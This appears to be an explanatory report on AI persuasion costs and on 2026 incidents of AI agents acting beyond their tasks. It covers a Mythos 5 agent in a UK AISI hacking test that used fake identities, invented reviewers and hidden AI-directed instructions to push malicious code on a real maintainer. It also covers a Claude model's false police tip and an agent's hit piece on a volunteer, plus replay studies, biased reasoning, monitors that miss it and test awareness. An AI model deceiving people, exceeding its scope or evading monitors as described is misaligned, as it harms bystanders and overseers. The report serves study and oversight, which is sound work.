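where $r$ is the share of the audience that holds a full conversation and $e$ is the average shift among those people. Here is an illustrative example. An operation has 80,000 followers, and 2% of them, or 1,600 people, hold a full conversation with its agent. Each shifts by 13 points on a 100-point scale, about the total effect that AI had in the contest with professional canvassers. The average shift over the whole audience is 0.02 × 13, or 0.26 points.

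The 2% figure is invented. Doubling either number would double the result, but the share of people who talk to the agent could in principle rise fiftyfold, whereas it is hard to see how an agent could move people by several times 13 points. An operation in this position would therefore gain more by getting more people to talk to its agent than by improving the agent's arguments.

The example also assumes that the other 98% don't change their views. If the operation's ordinary posts moved each of them by 0.3 points, that would add about 0.29 points to the average, slightly more than all the conversations together.

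In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. Using simulations, the researchers estimated that persuading a voter, including the cost of exposure, costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning.

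At those prices, persuading 10,000 voters would cost between $480,000 and $740,000 with a chatbot, compared with $1 million through ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful but far smaller than the saving on writing, where a model does for a few cents what takes a person half an hour. The researchers also found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily get more people to talk to a chatbot.

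The estimate may already be out of date. In the later experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models clearly outperformed a campaign-style video on immigration, which would lower the cost per voter if exposure cost the same. But a covert foreign group has expenses that a lawful campaign doesn't, because it has to hide the source of its money and replace the accounts it loses.

### Could agents make reach cheaper?

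However, agents could also do much of the work needed to gain reach. Mia Clark's job was to recruit people, give them assignments and read what they sent back. Somebody had to find suitable editors for the Iranian articles, write to them and answer their questions. Much of this work is done in writing, and an agent with an email account could do it for hundreds of editors or recruits at once. If so, the cost of reach would fall along with the cost of producing text, and the estimates above would be too reassuring.

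The evidence is strongest for pitching and other first contacts. The Iranian operators have shown that a model's emails and edits can help get unknown writers into print, although people chose the targets and managed the process. A news site called Acutus seems to have automated more. Tyler Johnston investigated the site for Model Republic and concluded that it almost certainly had no real reporters. According to Tom's Hardware, the site's software drafted and reviewed articles and sent bots with fake bylines to ask real people for quotes. The site published 94 articles in less than four months. But its loaded questions and offer of only a written interview made one of the people it contacted suspicious, which led to the investigation.

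Using agents to pitch articles may also work less well as it becomes more common. An outlet can publish only so many articles, and if agents multiply the number of submissions, editors will probably become warier of writers they have never met. The first group to pitch at scale would gain the most.

There is less evidence on recruitment. People accepted work at the Social Research Center from an employer who didn't exist, but human operators appear to have played her part. The AI Village agents did find a few volunteers for their park clean-up. An agent could save the cost of a manager, but a front organisation would still have to pay any real employees.

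The best evidence on whether AI agents can keep up relationships is a week-long chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues. Participants trusted the agent more than its human rivals, but they had agreed in advance to talk every day. Vinci, a former CIA officer, thinks the main danger lies in such relationships. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, he compares AI agents to a spy's handler, who manipulates people through sustained contact.

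Operators are at least interested in automating this work. In one of the Chinese operations covered by OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. But automation doesn't guarantee an audience, and Nimmo told CyberScoop that OpenAI had seen no signs that a Chinese attempt to interfere in an American debate had succeeded.

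An operation can also reach people through the chatbots they already use. Vinci describes Portal Kombat, a Russia-backed network that pushed more than 3.6 million stories across hundreds of websites in 2024. The network aims to get its claims into the material that chatbots draw on, so that chatbots repeat them to users who ask. NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks online disinformation, tested several chatbots and found that they regularly repeated the network's claims. The volume of text may be what gives the network its reach, even if nobody visits the websites.

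## An agent that deceived a software maintainer during a British government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well an AI agent could hack when the agent invented several identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, and the maintainer didn't accept the code. The agent was running on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity partners.

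AISI has a record of everything the agent did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. AISI and Anthropic have both rerun parts of the episode many times with small changes. Their results rule out some simple explanations, but it is still unclear why the agent carried on after writing that the website it was using was probably real.

### The exercise

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that resemble those of real organisations. An agent has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total.

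AISI gave the agents open access to the internet, partly so they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, and both choices were common practice among testers.

An error in the task prompt also led the agent, in a number of runs, to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The prompt didn't tell agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the wider internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend.

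### The proposed code change

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried the exercise's intended methods and failed, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). It then searched the internet for anything connected with the range. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes two coincidences that misled it. A public software project's name matched a word from the range's theme, and that project led the agent to another developer, whose email provider appeared in network records the agent had found. Neither developer was connected with AISI or the test.

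The agent planned to add malicious code to one developer's program, wait for a computer on the range to install the update, and then take control of that computer. Corrupting software that a victim already trusts is called a supply-chain attack. The program was open source, so anyone could read its code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and propose a change, known as a pull request. The project's maintainer decides whether to accept it.

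*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes an edited version of the agent's working notes. According to the notes, the agent first filed a misleading bug report, which also contained hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read it. When the maintainer didn't respond, the agent submitted a pull request that used a working bug fix as cover for malicious code.

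A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. It also posted from another account, posing as a user of the program who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the original account to thank this invented reviewer for the independent verification.

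Under other false names, the agent sent the developers five file transfers. It used two to deliver malicious files and three to try to persuade a real person to accept the code. The maintainer refused and closed the pull request. The agent spent 34 hours on the attempt and went through three versions of the malicious code.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. The alert was based on how the agent connected to the internet, like the technical signals Meta uses against fake accounts, and nobody at AISI was watching what the agent wrote.

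The invented reviewer made it look as if independent people agreed, a tactic Schroeder and colleagues also expect malicious swarms to use. The deception failed because people could read the code themselves instead of trusting anyone's opinion of it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

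Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Infobae reports that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in any of its internal evaluations. No researcher supplied a false name or suggested what to do next, unlike in the GPT-4 test with the TaskRabbit worker.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

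AISI reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope its staff had intended.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages don't reliably show how the models compare in general. The Hacker News points out that AISI hasn't established that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under matching conditions. The faulty prompt affected only some runs, and a model that received it more often would have had more reason to look for a way around the task.

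The runs also weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An agent is more likely to misuse a false account if it finds one that already works, so a single agent's behaviour could have raised the total.

The 19 actions varied in kind, and most belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. iTnews describes the GPT-5.6 Sol actions as technical. The model registered accounts with several network services and used them to put attack tools on the public internet, where the tools failed. The full campaign of invented reviewers and personal messages happened once, which shows that Mythos 5 is capable of such a campaign but not how often it would run one.

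### AISI's explanation and its caveats

AISI concludes that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. The task was difficult, and the agent kept looking for ways to complete it, some of which involved deceiving people. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards less acceptable methods, so the faulty prompt probably made matters worse. The prompt can't be the full explanation, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

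This is a clear example of unintended action, since AISI's staff wanted the agent to attack only the range. But because they had told it to hack, it only had to be wrong about its targets, whereas an agent answering customer emails would also have to start hacking on its own initiative. In a September analysis of other incidents involving its models, Anthropic argues for this reason that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its safeguards would provide further protection there. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic says that its own systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately.

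AISI saw only a small number of events, under very specific conditions. It found no evidence that they had caused real-world harm and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, and AISI stresses that they didn't break out of their sandbox, the environment that separates them from its other systems.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's openness but asks why, four days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, AISI was running this test without better live monitoring. AISI accepts much of the criticism, saying that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

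### Replaying the attack

Researchers can restart a model from a saved point in a transcript, change part of what it sees, and let it continue. If they do this many times, they can estimate how often the model would have behaved differently.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of Mythos 5's alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of scope. Its replays of the most serious run start from points both before and during the attack.

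Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, started their main replays when the agent was about to submit the malicious pull request. Like the AI Village agents, this one periodically condensed its history into a summary and continued from it. The researchers made as many as 16 corrections to this summary, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that nothing on the range used the program, and that an attack would affect real people. They then let the model work for up to 50 turns while another program, without internet access, generated realistic responses from the websites.

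| Where the replay started | What the researchers changed | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | 83% of replays began the attack |
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | Warned in the model's notes of harm to real people | 13% began the attack |
| During the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | 2% stopped |
| During the attack (Anthropic) | Added explicit evidence that the developers were real | 5% stopped |
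| Before the pull request (AISI) | Made 16 corrections to the summary | None of 25 replays stopped |
| Before the pull request (AISI) | Made the same corrections and added "DO NOT ATTACK" | 22 of 25 replays stopped |

Three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays from the same early point, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Since they usually did something else, the task's difficulty alone doesn't explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

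AISI counted a replay as continuing the attack even if the model only prepared its next step, so the result is slightly weaker than 25 completed attacks. The two teams' figures are also compatible, because 25 replays in a row without a stop would not be surprising if Mythos 5 stopped 5% of the time.

### Did the agent mistake the maintainer for a character?

A hacking exercise is fictional, and its network may contain invented companies and employees, so an agent could mistake a real developer for an invented one. The Mythos 5 agent called the developers "personas" in its notes. If it mistakenly believed they were invented, it intended no harm to anyone real, and learning that they were real should have stopped it.

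Information given before the attack reduced the share of replays in which Mythos 5 began it from 83% to 13%, but information given once the attack was under way made almost no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model direct questions at the point where each replay started. After about four corrections, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when the researchers let it continue from the same summary.

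The agent is just as inconsistent in the original transcript. Obsolete reports that it rejected one method early on because "causing real-world harm" was "completely off the table". Later it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", but continued. Infobae adds that the agent described the maintainers as part of the simulation but other people in the same discussion as real.

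Anthropic has already had to withdraw an explanation of this kind. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and it suggested that the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September, after closer study, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

The same caution applies to AISI's questions, because a model's answers don't directly show what drives its behaviour during a task. Asking about harm also raises a subject that might not otherwise come up. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The models may therefore sometimes have acted differently from what they said because they hadn't considered harm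 at all.

The size of the gap also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5 showed the gap with both wordings, so a mistake about who was real is not enough to explain its behaviour.

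### Momentum

Anthropic calls the difference between early and late replays "momentum". According to Infobae, once the model had taken several steps along a route, it treated its own progress notes as proof that the route was sound and then resisted later signs of harm.

This fits how long-running agents work. When an agent summarizes its history, it can drop the doubts about a guess and record the guess as fact. This agent's notes described the GitHub plan as its main line of attack and the developers as personas. A model that continues from such notes has no record of how weak the original connection was.

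However, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading labels with neutral ones in all their replays, and Mythos 5 still attacked. With all 16 corrections, the summary even included a statement that the plan would not lead to the flag. Bad notes may have helped start the attack, but they can't be the only reason it continued.

The two edits Anthropic compared also differed in more than timing. The early edit put a warning about harm into the model's own notes, while the late edit added outside evidence that the developers were real. A model may give more weight to a concern that appears to be its own than to a fact it comes across. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to insert the same words at both points.

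Sixteen facts that made the attack pointless and harmful never stopped the model, but adding the direct instruction "DO NOT ATTACK" to them stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. This suggests it mattered that AISI hadn't ruled out such methods in the original prompt. Mythos 5 still ignored an explicit prohibition three times, which is alarming. In one of those replays, it noticed that its summary contained contradictory statements, then worked out how to disguise the malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would normally put limits on scope in the system prompt or the user's message, not in a summary. They didn't test whether the model would obey more reliably there.

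### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think the agent's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. They call this motivated reasoning, the psychological term for reaching the conclusion you want and then finding arguments for it.

The researchers listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by AISI. But many human developers have such a file because they use the assistant. Another was that the environment must be artificial because the dates were in 2026, even though Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Others were circular. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a legitimate exercise would never require it to deceive a real outsider, so this person could not be real. The premise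 is reasonable, but it should have led the model to conclude that the exercise didn't require the deception.

There are several reasons to take the theory seriously:

- Every bad argument that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction.
- Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain them.
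- As the attack went on, Mythos 5 stated more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model judged the new evidence in those 25 replays and found that it pointed the opposite way in 18 of them, and supported a link between the maintainer and the test in only one.

In its September analysis, Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from that run, without the task history, they were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete.

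The evidence for bias is strong, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled their list by reading the models' answers, and it is easy to overlook a bad argument when its conclusion is correct. They acknowledge that the "motivation" is difficult to analyse, although they think it is probably to complete assigned tasks.

AISI suggests that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, since a model that finds a reason to disregard an obstacle finishes more tasks. AISI doesn't have the training data to check this, but Anthropic does. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate didn't rise as training went on. It takes this as evidence that its training tasks don't directly reward such reasoning, and it found no single root cause. The lack of an increase counts against AISI's hypothesis but doesn't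 refute it, because training could preserve an existing habit without making it more common.

Biased reasoning can mislead monitors, whatever its origin. Anthropic tested whether its own monitors would have caught the package incident. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but newer ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. An agent that sincerely writes down a bad excuse is therefore harder for these newer monitors to catch than one that writes down a plan to deceive.

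### One hundred simulated challenges

The replays all start from one unusual run. To find out whether the behaviour occurs in other situations, AISI built 100 different hacking challenges in which everything, including the internet, was simulated. Each challenge named an in-scope target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project.

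AISI first used this evaluation to assess OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Järviniemi and colleagues later reported similar figures for both models and added results for six others.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given in other runs |
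|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
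| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack wouldn't work, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that it would be wrong or out of scope. The difference matters because a more capable version of GPT-5.5 might overcome the practical problems GPT-5.5 cited. Consistent with this, the rate rises across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model wrote so much that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs.

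The result for GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. A model that has worked out that nobody can be hurt might attack when it otherwise wouldn't, so 32% may overstate the danger. But Astra also reasoned about real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, and the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the victims existed.

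A model's statement that it is in a simulation isn't a reliable excuse for bad behaviour, since Mythos 5 made such statements about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that a model treated real work as a simulation in 0.76% of the traffic from the company's internal use of its models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

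### Better behaviour or better guesses about the test

Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation. They may have better values, or they may have recognised the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, gives it a reason to behave well that might not apply in real work. Noticing that the victims are simulated has the opposite effect, weakening the model's reason to behave well.

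Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, although it correctly identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic gives more credit to training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

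There is some evidence for Anthropic's view. In September the company reported that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it hadn't used in training. Because Anthropic changed the training deliberately, this experiment is better evidence than a comparison of models that differ in many ways. But it measured how the models reasoned, not whether they would leave a real maintainer alone.

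Anthropic's own simulation recreated a hacking challenge that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. In AISI's simulation, those two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests count different actions, but a difference this large suggests that the result depends heavily on the scenario and that neither figure is a good estimate of how often the models would take harmful actions in real work.

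Both explanations are probably partly right. Newer models could reason more honestly and also recognise tests more often, and a simulation can't show how much each contributes if the model recognises it as a test.

### How AISI changed its tests

AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Under its August plans, staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and the monitoring should be able to block actions outside the task's scope. Extra checks are meant to ensure that each challenge is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

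AISI has also searched past tests for behaviour it might have missed, and iTnews reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by August. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the people the agent had contacted.

None of these measures depends on knowing why Mythos 5 attacked. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and aims to limit in advance what it could reach. However, an agent with less internet access is a less realistic stand-in for a human attacker, so AISI may learn less about what a criminal could do with it.

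The October explanations come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model. Both were frank about their mistakes, but each had an interest in how the blame was divided. AISI has agreed to share the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. METR's review was still to come when Järviniemi and colleagues published their study.

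## An invented police tip and a hostile blog post

The Mythos 5 agent deceived a software maintainer after AISI had told it to hack something. In 2026, two other agents caused trouble for strangers using only text, during tasks unrelated to hacking. One made up a witness statement and sent it to the Philadelphia police. The other published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

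Nobody measured whether either text changed anyone's mind. This matters less than it would for propaganda, because a false tip does damage by taking up a detective's time, even if the detective ends up not believing it.

### A witness who didn't exist

Philadelphia police collect tips about old cases through a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in the form on a page about an unsolved killing. According to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC News report on The Pulse of NH, the model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". It placed the sighting near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

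Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page gave no description of a suspect to match. The model also left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police couldn't have replied.

In an automated test, the model had to come up with example tasks that a visitor might want to do on randomly selected webpages, and then carry them out. The task might be looking up opening hours on a shop's website, but on a page with a tip form, the obvious task is to send a tip.

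Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The ban on personal data may be why the contact fields were empty. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, and they left the model to judge what was destructive. A false statement to a murder inquiry could reasonably count, but the model either judged wrongly or never made that judgment.

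Based on the transcript, Anthropic says Claude seemed to be creating example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis may change its view. This is plausible because the message reads like filler text in a demonstration, and the lie didn't help the model get past any obstacle. But Anthropic had already had to withdraw claims about what Claude believed during its hacking incidents, so the caveat matters. The distinction makes no difference to the police, since the message was written as if by a witness.

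### Would a clearer rule have stopped it?

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Other cases included models using a software flaw to run commands on a university's server and accessing data that required a fee. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

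The tip doesn't fit that description very well, because the model faced no obstacle and did what the task asked. AISI's explanation for Mythos 5 was that a nearly impossible task pushes a model towards worse methods. That doesn't apply either, since the task that led to the tip was easy and vague.

A rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented this message, but it wouldn't be reliable. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission and still submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, but izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says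 Haiku 4.5 also submitted 20 American visa applications during testing.

An agent can therefore send false information to an authority because nobody forbade it, or because it misunderstood which click would submit it. Better instructions help with the first problem but do little about the second. A technical block on submissions would deal with both.

### Seventy-two days

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that the company began reviewing its models' records in July, starting with hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It reviewed search tests and other work on live websites only later. These had seemed less dangerous, but the tip came from one of them.

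The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where a filter had marked it as spam, so it had never reached the investigators. They found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that its own safeguards didn't make the incident less serious. According to FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, the department met Anthropic's representatives the day after the notification and is working with the city's law department.

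Officials haven't explained why the filter caught the tip. The trigger might have been the wording, the blank fields or some technical sign of automation. It's therefore hard to tell how much luck was involved, and another department's filter might let the same message through. Making the form stricter is difficult because some witnesses will only come forward anonymously, and a form that allows anonymous tips can also be used to send false ones.

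Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, it also warns that the same behaviour could do much more harm as models become more capable. The company has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring are working. It has also built tools to detect and block such actions, and they blocked all the reported cases in testing. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so blocking them is a minimum requirement, and catching kinds of mistakes that nobody has seen yet would be a harder test.

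### A volunteer turns down some code

The second case involved Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement to the library. Willison (2026), who writes about AI and software, notes that the account was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use for simple jobs that suit newcomers.

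Shambaugh closed the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the issue was open only to human contributors and the volunteers had been struggling with a flood of AI-generated code. The request came from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.

The agent replied to the closure with a link to an article on its own website, dated 11 February and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh, quoted on the programmer's blog jmason.ie (2026), described it as an angry hit piece that disparaged his character and tried to damage his reputation. According to the blog, the agent later published more posts about the dispute.

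Shambaugh thought that a person who searched for his name and found the article would be confused, but he hoped they would ask him about it or look up the discussion on GitHub. He was less sure what another agent would do. An agent screening job applicants, for example, could find the article, treat it as an ordinary source and include the accusation in a summary. The employer might never see where it came from. A text can do harm this way even if it convinces no human reader, though nobody has shown that this has happened to Shambaugh.

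Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the dispute in a story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the journalists asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to collect quotes from his blog or to write the whole article. His site blocks AI programs, so the tool probably couldn't read it and made up plausible quotes instead. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. In one of them, Shambaugh supposedly warned that inaccurate content can become part of "a persistent public record". The false text reached readers because people at a trusted publication didn't check it, not because an agent acted on its own.

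### What came from the operator

The person who ran MJ Rathbun later came forward anonymously, and Longterm Wiki reproduces Shambaugh's post about their explanation. The operator said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, to see whether it could contribute to open source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between several models from different providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

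According to this version of events, the operator gave the agent a purpose, accounts and the freedom to use them. The purpose explains why the agent submitted code to Matplotlib, but not why it wrote the article, since attacking a maintainer doesn't help get code accepted. The agent therefore seems to have added the attack on its own, which would make it an unintended action.

The agent may not be responsible for all of it. The statement is anonymous, and someone who had ordered the attack would also have a motive to call it an experiment. An agent's standing instructions shape its manner as well as its goal, so an operator can make a hostile reply more likely without asking for one. The operator also kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared, without explaining why. Even if the article surprised them, they knew from then on what the agent could do.

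It is therefore uncertain exactly how much was the operator's doing and how much was the agent's. A log of the instructions and the agent's actions could settle this if the operator shared it and outsiders could verify it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic wrote the instructions and has the transcript, so it can say much more about what caused the tip.

### Credible enough for the channel

The tip and the article would probably do badly in a persuasion experiment. The tip was vague and contradicted the page it came from, and the article was a complaint about a minor code change. But police take tips seriously because a real one might solve a murder, and people who look someone up tend to read what comes up under the name. A text in either place doesn't have to win an argument, only resemble what people normally find there. The forged email to Peruvian schools worked in a similar way, although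 people planned it.

In each case the burden also fell on someone who hadn't agreed to deal with an agent, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments had at least agreed to take part. The Philadelphia police had to search their records, meet the company and involve lawyers over a message that no one had meant to send. Shambaugh had to explain himself in public and then correct a news site. His case is more troubling on this point because Matplotlib had reserved the task for humans.

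Because the tip came from Anthropic's own test, the company could find the message, stop the test and notify the police. The article came from ordinary use by an anonymous operator, and the switching between providers meant that no AI company could see the whole episode and step in. But Shambaugh knew about the attack at once because the agent sent him the link, while the police knew nothing for more than eleven weeks.

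The two texts also call for different kinds of checking. The tip described a sighting by a witness who didn't exist, which a detective could in principle have discovered. The article started from a real event, since Shambaugh did close the request, but the damaging part was the accusation that he did so out of prejudice, which is much harder to disprove.

### Anecdotes and counts

A sceptic can reasonably call these rare accidents that careless people made possible. Anthropic ran a model on random live webpages without telling it to leave forms alone, and an anonymous experimenter gave an agent its own accounts and didn't switch it off when it misbehaved. Both events became news because they were unusual. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes the tip as reportedly the first known case of an AI agent giving a false tip to the authorities. According to ITmedia, Anthropic runs its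 evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, so one bad result may be a tiny fraction of the total.

Carelessness is a correct explanation but not a very reassuring one, because most people who run agents have less expertise than Anthropic and will write worse instructions. The people who receive the messages cannot inspect the set-up.

It is hard to check whether such events are rare, because the available counts measure other things. The largest search is reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found four cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, all of which it already knew about, and nothing else of similar or worse severity. That is about one case per 2.3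 million transcripts reviewed by Claude. But a false tip is much less severe than a break-in, so the result can't be used to estimate how often models send messages like the one to Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered that message 19 days after publishing the analysis.

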